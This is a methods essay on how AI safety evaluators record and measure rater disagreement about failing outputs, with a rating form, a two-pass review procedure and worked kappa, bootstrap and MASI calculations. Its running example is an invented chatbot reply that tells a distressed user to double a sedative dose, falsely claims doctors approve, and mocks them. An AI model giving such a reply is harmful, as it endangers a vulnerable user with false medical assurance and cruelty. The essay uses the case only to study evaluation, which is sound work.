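# Reporting rater disagreement about harmful AI outputs when the verdict is shared and the failure type is not

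## What does it mean to agree that an output fails but not on how it fails?

Developers and outside evaluators of AI systems often ask people to judge whether a system's outputs are safe. People who judge the same outputs form a panel, and each member is a rater. The panel works from a safety criterion, a written rule or set of rules about what an acceptable output may contain. Each rater gives a verdict that the output either passes or fails the criterion. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate*, call these verdicts "nonviolating" and "violating". AILuminate is a safety benchmark for chatbots from MLCommons, a nonprofit that develops tests for AI systems.

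A rater who judges that an output fails can also record the type and severity of the failure. The failure type is the kind of harm or rule violation that the rater sees in the output, such as dangerous advice or harassment. Raters usually choose it from a taxonomy, which is a list of types with definitions. The AILuminate taxonomy has twelve types, including hate, privacy, defamation and specialized advice. Severity is the rater's judgment, on an ordered scale, of how bad the failure is. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety? (2026)* gives low/medium/high and levels 1 to 5 as typical scales. A severity rating describes the output and does not measure what happened to anyone. Ghosh and colleagues likewise designed their taxonomy for hazardous content, not for estimating the risk of actual harm.

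Some evaluators already collect these judgments separately. Participants in *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (2024) rate how harmful a prompt and image are on a five-step scale and answer a separate question about the type of harm. In *SalamahBench* (2026), an Arabic-language safety benchmark, one person confirms that a prompt could draw a harmful response, and another checks its hazard category. If the second person rejects the category, the prompt moves to a group called "Others" and still counts as harmful. Severity gets less attention. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) finds that many benchmarks score low-stakes and high-stakes failures alike, and names only two, ToolEmu and ODCV-Bench, that explicitly weight harm by severity.

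### Three raters and one bad reply

In an invented case, a distressed user in pain writes to a chatbot. The chatbot tells the user to double a sedative dose, falsely says that doctors approve the higher dose, and mocks the user. Three raters read the reply and fill in the same form.

| Rater | Verdict | Failure type | Severity (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | Fail | Dangerous advice | 5 |
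| Rater 2 | Fail | Harassment | 2 |
| Rater 3 | Fail | False claim | 4 |

A tally of verdicts gives three fails out of three, with no trace of the differences in the third column. The logic of the verdict explains why. As Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, put it, a single policy violation is enough to make a text unsafe. For this panel the rule is:

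fail = dangerous advice OR harassment OR false claim

Any one of the three terms makes the expression true, so raters can agree that an output fails while finding different types of failure. A pass is far more informative about type, because it means that the rater found none of them. With three types, seven combinations produce a verdict of "fail", and with twelve types, as in AILuminate, the number is 4,095.

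The severity column needs similar care because the two raters scored different failures. Rater 1 gave the advice a 5 and Rater 2 gave the mockery a 2, so the wide gap may overstate their disagreement. If asked about the mockery alone, Rater 1 might also have given it a 2.

Some panels never record the failure type. Ghosh and colleagues tell annotators that they must decide whether a response is unacceptable under any hazard category but need not decide which one. This is a sensible way to save effort if the only result reported is a pass or a fail.

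### Same label, different reasons

Researchers who study language annotation call this pattern "within-label variation", meaning that raters give the same label for different reasons. Their evidence comes from a task unrelated to safety, so it applies here only by analogy, where the label corresponds to the verdict and the reason to the failure type.

In natural language inference (NLI), people read a premise and a hypothesis and say whether the hypothesis is true, false or possibly either. *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe, 2023) introduces LiveNLI, a dataset in which annotators explained the labels they chose, with at least ten explanations for each of 122 items. In 16 items (about 13%), annotators chose the same label for very different reasons. In one of these items, the premise is a speaker complaining of being sick of winter because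 everything looks dead, and the hypothesis is "I'm so sick of summer." Two annotators answered "false", one because the speaker was talking about winter, not summer, and the other because somebody who hates winter for its dead foliage probably loves summer.

The 13% can't be assumed to hold for other data, because the sample leans heavily towards contested sentences. For 110 of the 122 items, no more than three of the five original annotators had agreed on a label. The count also depends on what qualifies as a different reason. Jiang and colleagues counted two explanations as different only if they focused on different parts of the sentences or made different assumptions. *LiTEx* (2025) sorts explanations into eight reasoning categories, and 613 of its 1,002 items (61.2%) had explanations for the same label in more than one category, even though each item had only three original explanations.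 One weakness of those explanations is that people wrote them to justify a label already fixed.

Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agree, Disagree, Explain*, applied the eight categories to LiveNLI, where annotators had explained their own choices. They compared four annotators who had labelled many of the same items. Even when all four gave the same label, only about 62% of the pairs of explanations fell in the same category.

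The reason can also shift inside one person. Riedler, Orth and colleagues (2026), in *In the Eye of the Beholder*, had the same five people judge each hypothesis twice, once against a photo caption and later against the photo itself. In 157 of 850 paired judgments the person kept the label and changed the reason; in 234 the person kept both. (The 850 come from items on which the pattern of disagreement had changed between caption and photo, so they too are a selected set.)

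Explanations in an inference task are an imperfect analogy for failure types, mainly because an explanation does little more than support a label, while a failure type is itself a finding. Several failure types can also apply to the same output.

### Four situations that look alike on the form

When three raters fail an output but choose three different failure types, the disagreement can have at least four causes, and the remedy depends on the cause. Oesterling and colleagues recommend quality control where raters have made mistakes and clearer wording where the policy is ambiguous.

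**Several failures are present, and each rater names one.** The sedative reply, as described, is an example. Without the mockery, Rater 2 would have nothing to report, but the false claim about doctors and the advice to double the dose would remain. Removing the false claim would still leave the advice. No rater is wrong, and all three might have ticked all three boxes if the form had allowed more than one type. A carefully drawn taxonomy does not prevent this. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024) describes an effort to make the hazard categories mutually exclusive, but an output several sentences long can still contain several hazards.

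**Two types overlap in definition.** Deletion does not help here, because the same words fall under both types. *Lost in Localization* (2025) presents RabakBench, a multilingual safety benchmark that defines the second level of "Hate" as harm or violence against protected groups. As this definition would suggest, that category and "Physical Violence" occur together more often than any other pair. Two raters could understand a call to attack a minority in the same way and still choose different types.

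Categories also overlap when one list mixes answers to different questions. *ATBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, classifies unsafe behavior separately by the source of the risk, how the failure appears and the harm that follows. Most short lists don't separate these. One rater could label the sentence in which the chatbot vouches for the dose "dangerous advice" because of the likely injury, while another could label it "false claim" because of the faulty content.

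**The raters read the output differently.** Rater 2 may take the whole reply as sarcasm, a taunt like "go on, take twice as much". On that reading, the chatbot gives no real advice and makes no sincere claim about doctors, so its only failure is cruelty. Rater 1 takes the words at face value. The two readings would explain the gap between a 2 and a 5.

Raters in this position may feel no doubt. *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanations* (Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe, 2023), an earlier paper on LiveNLI, reports that 83% of responses contained a single label, although annotators could choose several. Much of the variation was between people who each had a clear view. Riedler and colleagues found something similar when they asked raters for their confidence on a six-point scale. It averaged about 4.7 even on items that split the panel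 three to two.

**One rater is mistaken.** Suppose the chatbot had written that doctors do *not* approve the dose, and Rater 3 missed the "not". Rater 3 would choose the wrong failure type but still give the right verdict, since the reply fails on other grounds. Such mistakes are hard to catch on a safety panel when every rater ticks "fail", because no verdict stands out. In LiveNLI, by contrast, Jiang and colleagues found six responses, on three items, whose writers had misread the sentences, and all six had labels that differed from the other responses to those items, which was a clue to the mistake.

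Mistakes are hard to tell apart from different readings. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) separates what annotators believe the correct label to be from how reliably they express that belief. Ticking the wrong box is clearly a problem of expression. The skipped "not" is harder to classify, because Rater 3 accurately recorded a belief but would have changed it on a second look.

In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) made that second look into a procedure. Four annotators labelled 500 inference items and explained each label. At least a month later, they judged whether each explanation, including their own, made sense for its label, without seeing who had written it. A label counted as an error if none of the people who had given it still endorsed their own explanation. Annotators endorsed 1,712 of their own 1,933 explanations (about 89%), yet 188 of the 500 items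 contained an error by this definition.

The procedure identifies answers that annotators will retract, which are not always the answers that others think are wrong. In one example, the premise was that the price of newspaper preprints "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents", and the hypothesis was that they can cost as much as $5. One annotator answered "false" and later withdrew the answer, although two of the other three still thought the explanation made sense.

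A safety panel could run the same check on failure types by showing the raters of the sedative reply one another's forms. If each rater adds the types missing from their own form, this suggests the reply has several failures. If they say they all meant the same problem in the same sentence, the definitions of the types probably overlap. A rater who rejects the other types and can explain why has probably read the reply differently, and one who withdraws a type has admitted a mistake.

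### What depends on the failure type

Even after the panel agrees that the sedative reply fails, the developer has to decide what to change. Training the chatbot to withhold dosing instructions would address Rater 1's complaint but might do nothing about the chatbot's mockery or invented medical endorsements. Ghosh and colleagues argue more generally that a breakdown by hazard lets developers direct their effort. An overall rate can mislead them. In tests with spoken input, *Safety for Whom?* (2026) found that the model Muse Spark 1.2 had a comparatively low overall rate of unsafe responses but was disproportionately vulnerable to psychological harm. However, a breakdown is useful only if failures are assigned to the right types. AILuminate's prompts come with a hazard category, but its annotators do not assign one to the response, so a reply that breaks some other rule could be counted in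 the wrong category.

The failure type also determines which rule the output broke, and this depends more on how the rules are defined than on the everyday names for failures. Under the AILuminate standard, Rater 1's "dangerous advice" fits Specialized Advice, but the violation is giving medical advice without a disclaimer. Ghosh and colleagues tell annotators not to assess such advice for accuracy, so Rater 3's "false claim" has no category of its own. Defamation covers only falsehoods likely to injure a living person's reputation, and the remark about doctors could count at most as an assurance that something dangerous is safe, which also belongs to Specialized Advice. Mockery falls under Hate only if it demeans the user for a sensitive personal characteristic. The three types on the panel's form therefore fall under one rule, or two if a rater reads the advice as encouraging self-harm.

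Evaluations are hard to compare for the same reason, since two panels can report the same share of failing outputs but have counted different things. Even successive tests from one organization differ. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) uses a later version of the AILuminate standard with the same taxonomy, but leaves out Specialized Advice, the category that best fits the sedative reply. Its annotation rubric is also separate from the rules that turn scores into violations, so MLCommons can change the threshold for a fail without changing what annotators record. The differences are larger between organizations. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) counts at least ten non-equivalent labelling schemes, from binary offensiveness to twelve-category hazard hierarchies. To compare the datasets, the researchers mapped every scheme onto six categories of their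 own. They call each mapping "a documented judgment, not a measurement", and they keep the original labels so that a reader who disagrees can redo it.

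## What should each rater record?

An evaluator can merge detailed judgments into a pass or a fail, but can't recover the detail afterward unless someone has kept the original labels. *SalamahBench* combines several older datasets and lost detail from two of them. One had scores for several dimensions of harm, and the researchers kept only the dimension with the highest score. The other had severity levels, which they discarded because their benchmark distinguishes only safe from unsafe.

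The form below therefore collects more than most reports will print. The middle column gives what Rater 1 might enter for the sedative reply.

| Field | Rater 1's entry | What it makes possible later |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | Fail | Counting the outputs that fail |
| Every type present | Dangerous advice | Telling one failure from several |
| Primary type | Dangerous advice | Putting each output in one row of a table without deleting the other types |
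| Severity of each type | Dangerous advice: 5 | Comparing scores for the same failure |
| Passage relied on | The sentence about doubling the dose | Checking whether two raters mean the same words |
| One-line reason | "An overdose could kill the user" | Spotting different readings and mistakes |
| Ambiguity flag | Off | Finding outputs that need more context or a clearer rule |
| Other | Blank | Finding failures that the taxonomy lacks |

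A rater's professional framework may matter too, but raters can declare that once, before they start.

### What each field adds

A separate verdict is worth recording even if raters list every failure type they find. It exposes slips, such as a ticked type on a form marked "pass", and it lets a rater fail an output that fits none of the listed types. The verdict can look redundant because one type is enough for a fail, and in *BEAVERTAILS*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) made it follow from the types. Their annotators read a question together with a chatbot's answer, and the pair counted as safe only if it was free of risk under all 14 categories of harm.

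Each rater should score the severity of each failure type they record, because the number of types is a poor measure of severity. Ji and colleagues found that an answer with several categories of harm was not necessarily more unsafe than an answer with one.

Raters should choose the primary type themselves, because the most severe failure may not be the main reason for their verdict. Suppose Rater 3 scores the dangerous advice 5 for severity and the false claim 4, but fails the reply mainly because the false claim makes the advice believable. A rule that selects the type with the highest score, like the one in SalamahBench, would classify this judgment as dangerous advice.

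The passage and the reason help distinguish the causes of disagreement. If Rater 1 and Rater 3 both highlight the sentence about doctors but choose different types, the definitions probably overlap. If Rater 1 highlights the dosing instruction instead, the two raters have probably found separate failures. A reason can also reveal a mistake. If Rater 3 misses a "not", as in one version of the case, the reason "says doctors approve" would contradict the highlighted words.

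Lyu and Rahmani (2026), in *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, make a similar argument for automated labelling. In their system, a language model records facts about a prompt and two responses, such as the topic and whether a response is a refusal. Fixed rules then turn these facts into a verdict on each response and a preference between them. In one stored example, a request about attorney advertising, a reader who disagrees with the result can challenge the topic, the description of a response, the rule or the ranking separately. But this record, like a rater's highlighted passage, only shows how an answer was reached, and the answer may still be wrong.

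Raters also need a way to record doubt alongside their verdict. In *AEGIS2.0*, a safety dataset from NVIDIA, Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2025) let annotators label a text "Needs Caution" when they were unsure whether it was toxic or lacked the context to decide. The researchers counted these texts as safe in all their experiments, though they note that a stricter system could count them as unsafe. Because the label replaced a verdict, it doesn't show which way an annotator was leaning.

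Whether a middle category counts as unsafe can change a result considerably. SalamahBench uses an automated classifier that can label a response "controversial". For the model Karnak 1, the rate of unsafe responses was 9.1% without the controversial ones and 19.8% with them.

A separate flag avoids this problem by letting raters record both their best guess and their doubt. In *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), two experts labeled a sample of actions by AI agents that operate phones. The experts chose one of three outcomes in every case and could also flag the case as ambiguous.

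Confidence differs slightly from ambiguity, since a rater can be certain that an output has two reasonable readings. Ji and colleagues collected confidence on a scale from 0 to 3. Such scores are useful for finding hesitant raters but a poor guide to contested outputs, because Riedler and colleagues' raters remained fairly confident even when the panel split three to two. If the form has room for only one of the two fields, the ambiguity flag is the better choice, ideally with a short menu of causes such as "missing context" and "unclear rule".

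"Other" matters most when the list of types is short. The main AEGIS2.0 list has twelve categories, including harassment, but none for bad medical advice or false claims in general. Raters 1 and 3 might both have had to choose "Other" for the sedative reply. Ghosh and colleagues asked annotators who chose "Other" to pick from a list of further hazards or describe the hazard themselves, and to explain the choice. They later sorted the descriptions into nine additional categories, including "Unauthorized Advice" and "Political/Misinformation/Conspiracy", which they could not have done from the "Other" label alone.

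### What a blank means

Rater 1 left the box for harassment empty. Rater 1 may have missed the mockery, or may have noticed it and decided it was too mild to count. Treating every blank as "no" records a vote against harassment in both cases, although in the first case the data is missing.

The AEGIS2.0 instructions add a third possible reason for an empty box. Annotators had to select the "minimum set" of categories and avoid overlapping ones where they could, though they could choose three or four if the text called for it. Under this rule, a rater might agree that the mockery is harassment and still leave the box empty because another category seems to cover it.

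Tang and colleagues describe the same ambiguity in phone agents. An agent may avoid a harmful tap because it recognized the danger or because it could not operate the screen. AutoGLM 9B avoided the unsafe action in 90.5% of risky situations, but it took the safe action in only 19.0% and did nothing useful in 71.5%. Counting every harmless outcome as a safe choice would have made a weak agent look careful.

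Blanks can also cluster in the worst cases. Lyu and Rahmani had their language model classify 200 prompts, and it returned no usable answer for eight of them. All eight were among the 22 prompts labelled harmful and about self-harm in the panel's records. The researchers recorded the eight as failures rather than filling in default values. If they had entered "no", a 4% loss of answers overall would have hidden a loss of more than a third in that group. Human raters could produce the same pattern if they skip distressing items.

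### A second pass over the types that anyone named

Explicit answers solve the problem of blanks. Every rater can answer yes or no for every type in the taxonomy, as in BeaverTails, but collecting the answers in two passes takes less work.

In the first pass, raters fill in the form alone, without seeing a proposed label or anyone else's answers. The evaluator then lists every failure type any rater named for the output, including anything under "other", along with the passage for each type. The list leaves out who named each type and how many raters did.

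In the second pass, every rater marks each listed type as present, absent or impossible to tell. They add a severity score for each type they mark present and a short reason for each type they mark absent. Raters who judged the output acceptable also take part, because they may have missed something. The evaluator stores the new answers beside the old ones without overwriting anything.

Suppose that Rater 2 took the sedative reply as sarcasm. The second pass might then produce these results:

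| Type | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous advice | Present, 5 (first pass) | Absent: "a taunt, not advice" | Present, 5 |
| Harassment | Present, 2 | Present, 2 (first pass) | Present, 1 |
| False claim | Present, 3 | Absent: "not a sincere claim" | Present, 4 (first pass) |

In the first pass, the raters left six of these nine cells blank. On a second look, they accept the failure in four of those cells and reject it in two. After the first pass, each type had one supporter, so all three types looked equally doubtful. Now all three raters find harassment, while only Rater 2 disputes the other two types, and the reasons show why. The scores are also easier to compare, and those for the mockery range only from 1 to 2.

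This procedure resembles the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. Experts on a panel answer a questionnaire separately, see an anonymous summary of the group's answers, and answer again, often over several rounds. Many Delphi panels work towards a consensus, but here the second pass only has to fill in blanks, so one round is enough and nobody needs to move towards the majority. Weber-Genzel and colleagues' anonymous review of explanations is a closer precedent.

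The second pass has two weaknesses. First, a failure that all three raters overlook in the first pass never reaches the list. The evaluator can estimate how often this happens by having raters go through the whole taxonomy for a random sample of outputs. Second, a rater may accept a type merely because another rater named it. To check for this, the evaluator can occasionally add to the list a type that an expert has ruled out for that output. If raters often mark these decoys as present, their other second-pass answers deserve less trust.

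Second-pass answers are also no longer independent, so agreement figures should come from the first pass. In their work on phone agents, Tang and colleagues hid the agent's identity, the reference labels, the automated scores and the other expert's judgments from each expert, and calculated agreement before a third expert settled the disputed cases. The first two experts agreed on 86.1% of 158 representative outputs and 85.0% of 40 borderline ones. SalamahBench also reports its two annotators' agreement on response safety before adjudication, which was 85.8%.

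### How the form steers the answers

The BeaverTails project changed its rating form after two weeks. At first, annotators judged in a single step whether a question and answer were safe and then ranked the answers. They often disagreed with the researchers, notably about whether an incorrect answer was harmful just because it was incorrect, and about how a chatbot should handle subjects such as gun control. Ji and colleagues then split the safety judgment into 14 questions, one for each category of harm, and moved the ranking to a second stage. Agreement in their quality checks rose by about 15%. DICES, a 2023 dataset of safety ratings for chatbot conversations, also collects sub-ratings by type of concern.

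Agreement in BeaverTails rose from 60–70% to 88–92% over two months, which is encouraging, but the 14 new questions aren't the only likely cause. The researchers also discussed annotators' questions almost daily and rejected batches that fell below 90% agreement, so practice and feedback probably contributed. The figure also measures agreement with the research team, so part of the gain may be annotators learning what the team wanted. The new questions may still be useful, and a fair test would be to give the old and new forms to similar raters at the same time.

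**Question order.** A rater who gives the verdict first may stop after finding one failure type that justifies it. A rater who starts with the types has to keep looking, but may begin to see faint signs of every hazard on the list. In AEGIS2.0, annotators could decide that a text was safe at the start or reach "safe" by elimination, so the data may mix both approaches. A panel should fix one order. Asking for the verdict first keeps the list from influencing it, and reversing the order for a random tenth of the outputs would show whether order matters.

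Forcing raters to choose a single failure type can create disagreement where none exists. Imagine that all three raters see all three failures in the sedative reply and each picks one at random. They all pick the same type in only three of the 27 possible combinations, so a panel in complete agreement would look unanimous one time in nine. Real raters don't choose at random, but the problem arises whenever failures occur together. In BeaverTails, for example, the categories for discrimination and hate speech have a correlation of 0.41.

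Raters can confirm a proposed label, as SalamahBench's validators do, more quickly than they can choose one, but confirming it shows only that they accept the label, not that they would have chosen it. If an evaluator proposed "harassment" for the sedative reply, Raters 1, 2 and 3 could all confirm it after their second look. Raters 1 and 3 could just as honestly confirm "false claim", so the result depends on which label is proposed first. Rejections also lose information, because SalamahBench puts rejected prompts in an "Others" group with prompts that never fitted the taxonomy, and leaves the whole group out of its average across named categories.

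In an earlier stage of their work, Tang and colleagues had reviewers check candidate situations with the proposed label in view. Of 477 recorded decisions, 384 were "correct", 59 "wrong" and 34 "skip". An acceptance rate of about 80% may mean that the labels were good, that reviewers deferred to them, or both. To find out, an evaluator could hide the proposed label from half the raters.

A short list of categories keeps raters from recording everything they see. Lyu and Rahmani compared their model's ten topics with the judgments of six people who had used only four. Of the 40 mismatches, 30 involved topics that were not on the human list, so we can learn little from those 30 about who was right. A long list covers more, but its categories also overlap more, which Ji and colleagues acknowledge as a weakness of their 14 categories.

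Lyu and Rahmani's raters did not all use the same form. Two had a single box for requests framed as a search for knowledge. The other four had separate boxes for education and research, and the researchers counted a tick in either as a yes. People may tick more often when given two boxes instead of one, even if their opinions are identical.

Tired raters may click "no" down the whole column or favor the types near the top, especially when the list is long. Shuffling the types for each output would spread this bias across the types, but it would slow raters down because they learn where each type is. Giving each rater a different fixed order is more practical. The evaluator can then compare how often raters tick types early and late in a shift, and repeat a few outputs to see whether the answers change.

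### The cost in rater time

The number of yes-or-no judgments gives a first estimate of the cost. A full checklist with *K* types takes *nK* judgments from *n* raters. If the raters name *m* different types in the first pass and tick *t* boxes between them, the second pass takes

*nm* − *t*

further judgments. For the sedative reply this is 3 × 3 − 3 = 6. A full checklist would take 36 judgments with the twelve AILuminate types and 42 with the 14 in BeaverTails. When all the raters name the same single type, the second pass takes none, so the extra work falls on outputs where the first forms differ.

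The extra time depends mostly on how long raters need to reread the output. Suppose rereading takes one minute and each judgment, with its score or reason, takes 15 seconds. Each rater of the sedative reply would spend another minute and a half, and a thousand similar outputs would take each rater 25 hours. At the $7.02 to $9.09 an hour that Ji and colleagues estimated for their annotators in 2023, that would cost roughly $175 to $227 per rater. Specialists such as doctors would cost far more.

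Checking labels also takes time. For AEGIS2.0, the project leads regularly re-examined 15 of every 100 items that three annotators had completed. Annotators usually had at least one full working day between batches to correct their own labels.

An evaluator with a small budget can require reasons only for the primary type and for types that a rater rejects in the second pass. Raters who pass an output can leave the remaining fields blank unless another rater fails it. The form can omit confidence scores if it has an ambiguity flag. It should still record the types and passages, because they are harder to reconstruct later than to collect during rating.

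AEGIS2.0 shows how simplifying the rating task can lose a distinction that is needed later. To keep the task manageable, annotators labelled each conversation as a whole, without separate labels for the user's prompt and the chatbot's response. When a conversation was labelled unsafe, the researchers could not tell whether the response was harmful or had properly refused a harmful request, so they had three language models decide. On one test of responses, classifiers trained with the language models' labels had an F1 score (maximum 1) above 0.75, compared with 0.51 with the conversation labels alone.

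## How is agreement measured at each level?

The simplest measure is percentage agreement, which is the number of outputs on which two raters give the same answer divided by the number they both rated. Its weakness is that raters can agree by chance. Two people who each mark half the outputs as failures at random will agree on about half of them.

Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

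κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed share of matching answers. Pₑ is the share expected to match if each rater assigned labels at random but used each label as often as they actually did. Kappa is 1 when the raters always agree, 0 when they agree as often as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less often than that.

### Three kappas from the same forms

Suppose Raters A and B judge the same 100 outputs and choose dangerous advice, harassment or false claim as the primary type for each output they fail. They agree on passing 50 and failing 40. Rater A alone fails six, two of each type. Rater B alone fails four: two for dangerous advice, one for harassment and one for a false claim. The types they chose for the 40 shared fails compare as follows.

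| | B: dangerous advice | B: harassment | B: false claim | Total for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: dangerous advice | 10 | 3 | 5 | 18 |
| A: harassment | 2 | 6 | 2 | 10 |
| A: false claim | 6 | 2 | 4 | 12 |
| Total for B | 18 | 11 | 11 | 40 |

The raters agree on the verdict for 90 of the 100 outputs. Rater A fails 46 and Rater B fails 44, so by chance they would both fail 0.46 × 0.44 = 0.202 of the outputs and both pass 0.54 × 0.56 = 0.302. The total agreement expected by chance is Pₑ = 0.505, and the verdict kappa is (0.900 − 0.505) / (1 − 0.505) = 0.80.

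Only the 40 shared fails count toward agreement on type. The raters agree on the 10 + 6 + 4 = 20 outputs along the diagonal, so Pₒ is 0.500. Chance agreement is (18 × 18 + 10 × 11 + 12 × 11) / 40² = 0.354, so the conditional type kappa is (0.500 − 0.354) / (1 − 0.354) = 0.23.

An evaluator could instead treat "pass" and the three types as four labels for a single question. The raters then agree on 50 + 20 = 70 outputs. Rater A uses the four labels 54, 20, 12 and 14 times, and Rater B uses them 56, 20, 12 and 12 times, so Pₑ is 0.374. The four-label kappa is (0.700 − 0.374) / (1 − 0.374) = 0.52.

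The 0.52 is calculated correctly, but a very different panel can produce the same number. In a hypothetical panel, Raters C and D use each of the four labels exactly as often as A and B did. They agree on passing 40 outputs and failing 30, and they name the same failure type for all 30. Rater C alone fails another 16 outputs, and Rater D alone fails the other 14.

| | Raters A and B | Raters C and D |
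|---|---|---|
| Outputs with different verdicts | 10 | 30 |
| Shared fails with different types | 20 | 0 |
| Verdict kappa | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| Conditional type kappa | 0.23 | 1.00 |
| Four-label kappa | 0.52 | 0.52 |

Raters A and B may need clearer definitions of the types, or a form that lets them tick more than one. Raters C and D need a clearer line between passing and failing. A reader who saw only the four-label kappa could not tell which case applied.

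### Which outputs belong in the type comparison

The idea of a conditional kappa also appears in research on language inference. Hong and colleagues calculate two of them for each pair of annotators, with L standing for the label and T for the category of reasoning in the explanation:

- κ(T|L) is agreement on the category, among items where the two annotators chose the same label.
- κ(L|T) is agreement on the label, among items where their categories match.

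In their data, κ(L|T) was higher than κ(T|L). On a safety panel, the verdict corresponds to the label and the failure type to the category, so the 0.23 above is a version of κ(T|L). The reverse measure, κ(L|T), can't be calculated here because raters name a type only when they fail an output. Two raters who name the same type must both have failed it, so observed and chance agreement are both 100% and the formula becomes zero divided by zero.

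Every label in an inference study comes with an explanation, but a pass in a safety panel has no failure type, so the evaluator has to decide how to treat outputs that raters agree should pass.

In *A Decomposition-Based Approach for Evaluating and Analyzing Inter-Annotator Disagreement*, Levi, Rappoport and Shenhav (2022) had annotators mark which of three plot elements appeared in sentences from news articles. The researchers first measured agreement on whether a sentence contained any plot element, and the average kappa was 0.70. They then dropped the sentences on which the annotators disagreed about this and measured agreement on each element, where the average kappa was 0.83. But they kept the sentences in which neither annotator had found any element, and these count as matches on all three.

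The same choice affects the type kappa for Raters A and B, which rises from 0.23 to 0.64 if the 50 shared passes are included with "no type" as a fourth label. Shared passes are not evidence of whether raters agree on *how* an output fails, so this comparison should exclude them.

### What the conditional kappa can't show

The type comparison includes only outputs that both raters failed, so it depends on their verdicts. Suppose Rater B becomes more lenient and passes ten of the 20 outputs on which the two raters had named different types, about half from each disputed cell of the table. The conditional type kappa rises from 0.23 to about 0.48 because half of the disputed outputs have left the sample, even though neither rater has changed their mind about a type. The verdict kappa falls from 0.80 to 0.59. Readers therefore need both kappas and the number of shared fails.

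The second pass, reported separately, offers a partial check because it includes raters who passed the output.

The subset of shared fails can also be very small. Raters A and B had 40 shared fails because they failed nearly half of the outputs. If they had both failed the same 4% of outputs instead, they would have needed to rate 1,000 outputs to get 40.

Kappa depends on how the labels divide up the answers, and the verdict has two labels while the type has three. Subtracting the type kappa of 0.23 from the verdict kappa of 0.80 therefore does not isolate the extra difficulty of naming a type. On the same raters' forms, the kappa for the shared fails rises from 0.23 to 0.42 if the evaluator merges dangerous advice and false claims into one type, and falls to 0.19 if the evaluator merges harassment and false claims instead.

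Comparisons between studies have the same problem, since panels rarely share a taxonomy. Zapf, Castell and colleagues (2016) add in *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data* that reliability figures depend strongly on how common each category is, so values from different studies may not be comparable. Many researchers still translate kappas into words using a scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977, on which 0.80 is "substantial" and 0.23 is "fair". These words are less informative than the kappas themselves, and James (2026) notes in *Counting on Consensus*, a survey of agreement measures, that not all researchers accept such thresholds.

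### Intervals for small samples

A kappa from 40 outputs needs an interval around it to show how much it might change with another sample. Zapf and colleagues recommend the bootstrap, which works as follows:

1. From the *N* outputs in the sample, draw *N* at random with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all. Keep all the raters' answers to an output together.
2. Calculate kappa for the new sample.
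3. Repeat this many times (Zapf and colleagues used 1,000) and sort the results. The middle 95% form the interval.

For the conditional type kappa, the evaluator should draw each sample from all 100 outputs and then pick out the shared fails, because the number of shared fails would also vary from sample to sample.

A large-sample approximation gives a range of about 0.68 to 0.92 for Raters A and B's verdict kappa, and about −0.01 to 0.47 for their conditional type kappa. A bootstrap should give similar ranges. The raters' agreement on type could therefore be anywhere from chance level to moderate.

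Published intervals from samples of this size are just as wide. In *Economic Policy Uncertainty Index for Poland* (2026), one pair of coders reached a kappa of 0.47 when classifying 40 articles, with a 95% interval from 0.16 to 0.73. Halving the interval's width takes roughly four times as many items, which would mean 160 shared fails for Raters A and B.

The intervals are approximate. When Zapf and colleagues simulated samples of 50, 100 and 200 items, the intervals came closest to containing the true value 95% of the time with 200 items. The choice of software also matters, because an older bootstrap method, which Krippendorff proposed for his agreement measure, doesn't keep each item's ratings together. In simulations with 100 items, that method's 95% intervals typically contained the true value only about 60% of the time.

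The bootstrap addresses only the uncertainty that comes from small samples. If a lenient rater has removed the hardest outputs from the comparison, resampling the rest doesn't correct for their absence. It also doesn't make a kappa over two labels comparable with a kappa over three.

### Raters who name several types

When raters tick every type they see, the evaluator has to compare sets of types. Jaccard similarity is the number of types both raters ticked divided by the number at least one rater ticked. Jaccard distance is 1 minus Jaccard similarity.

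Passonneau (2006), in *Measuring Agreement on Set-valued Items (MASI) for Semantic and Pragmatic Annotation*, introduced a measure that also takes account of how two sets differ. MASI multiplies the Jaccard similarity by:

- 1 if the sets are identical
- 2/3 if one set contains the other
- 1/3 if the sets overlap but each has something the other lacks
- 0 if they have nothing in common

MASI distance is again 1 minus the result.

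| One rater | Another rater | Jaccard distance | MASI distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice, harassment | Advice, harassment | 0 | 0 |
| Advice, harassment, false claim | Harassment | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| Advice, harassment | Harassment, false claim | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| Advice | Harassment | 1 | 1 |

The second row shows what Raters 1 and 2 recorded after their second look at the sedative reply. Jaccard distance is the same in the second and third rows, but MASI distance is smaller when one rater's list of types contains all of the other's. MASI distance therefore suits safety panels, where raters may stop at the first failure they find. Both measures still count an empty box as a "no".

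Neither distance corrects for chance on its own. An evaluator can add the correction by using the distance inside Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the average distance between raters' answers to the same output, and Dₑ is the average distance between answers drawn from the whole dataset regardless of output. *THAI Speech Emotion Recognition (THAI-SER) corpus* (2025) combines alpha with MASI distance because annotators could choose several emotions for one item and the number of annotators varied.

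Another approach treats each type as a separate yes-or-no question. Moons and Vandervieren (2023), in *Measuring Agreement Among Several Raters Classifying Subjects Into One-or-More (Hierarchical) Nominal Categories*, build a measure from a kappa for each category. The measure can give some categories more weight and handle subcategories that raters see only after choosing a main category. If every rater chooses exactly one category, the result equals Fleiss' kappa, a standard measure for panels of raters.

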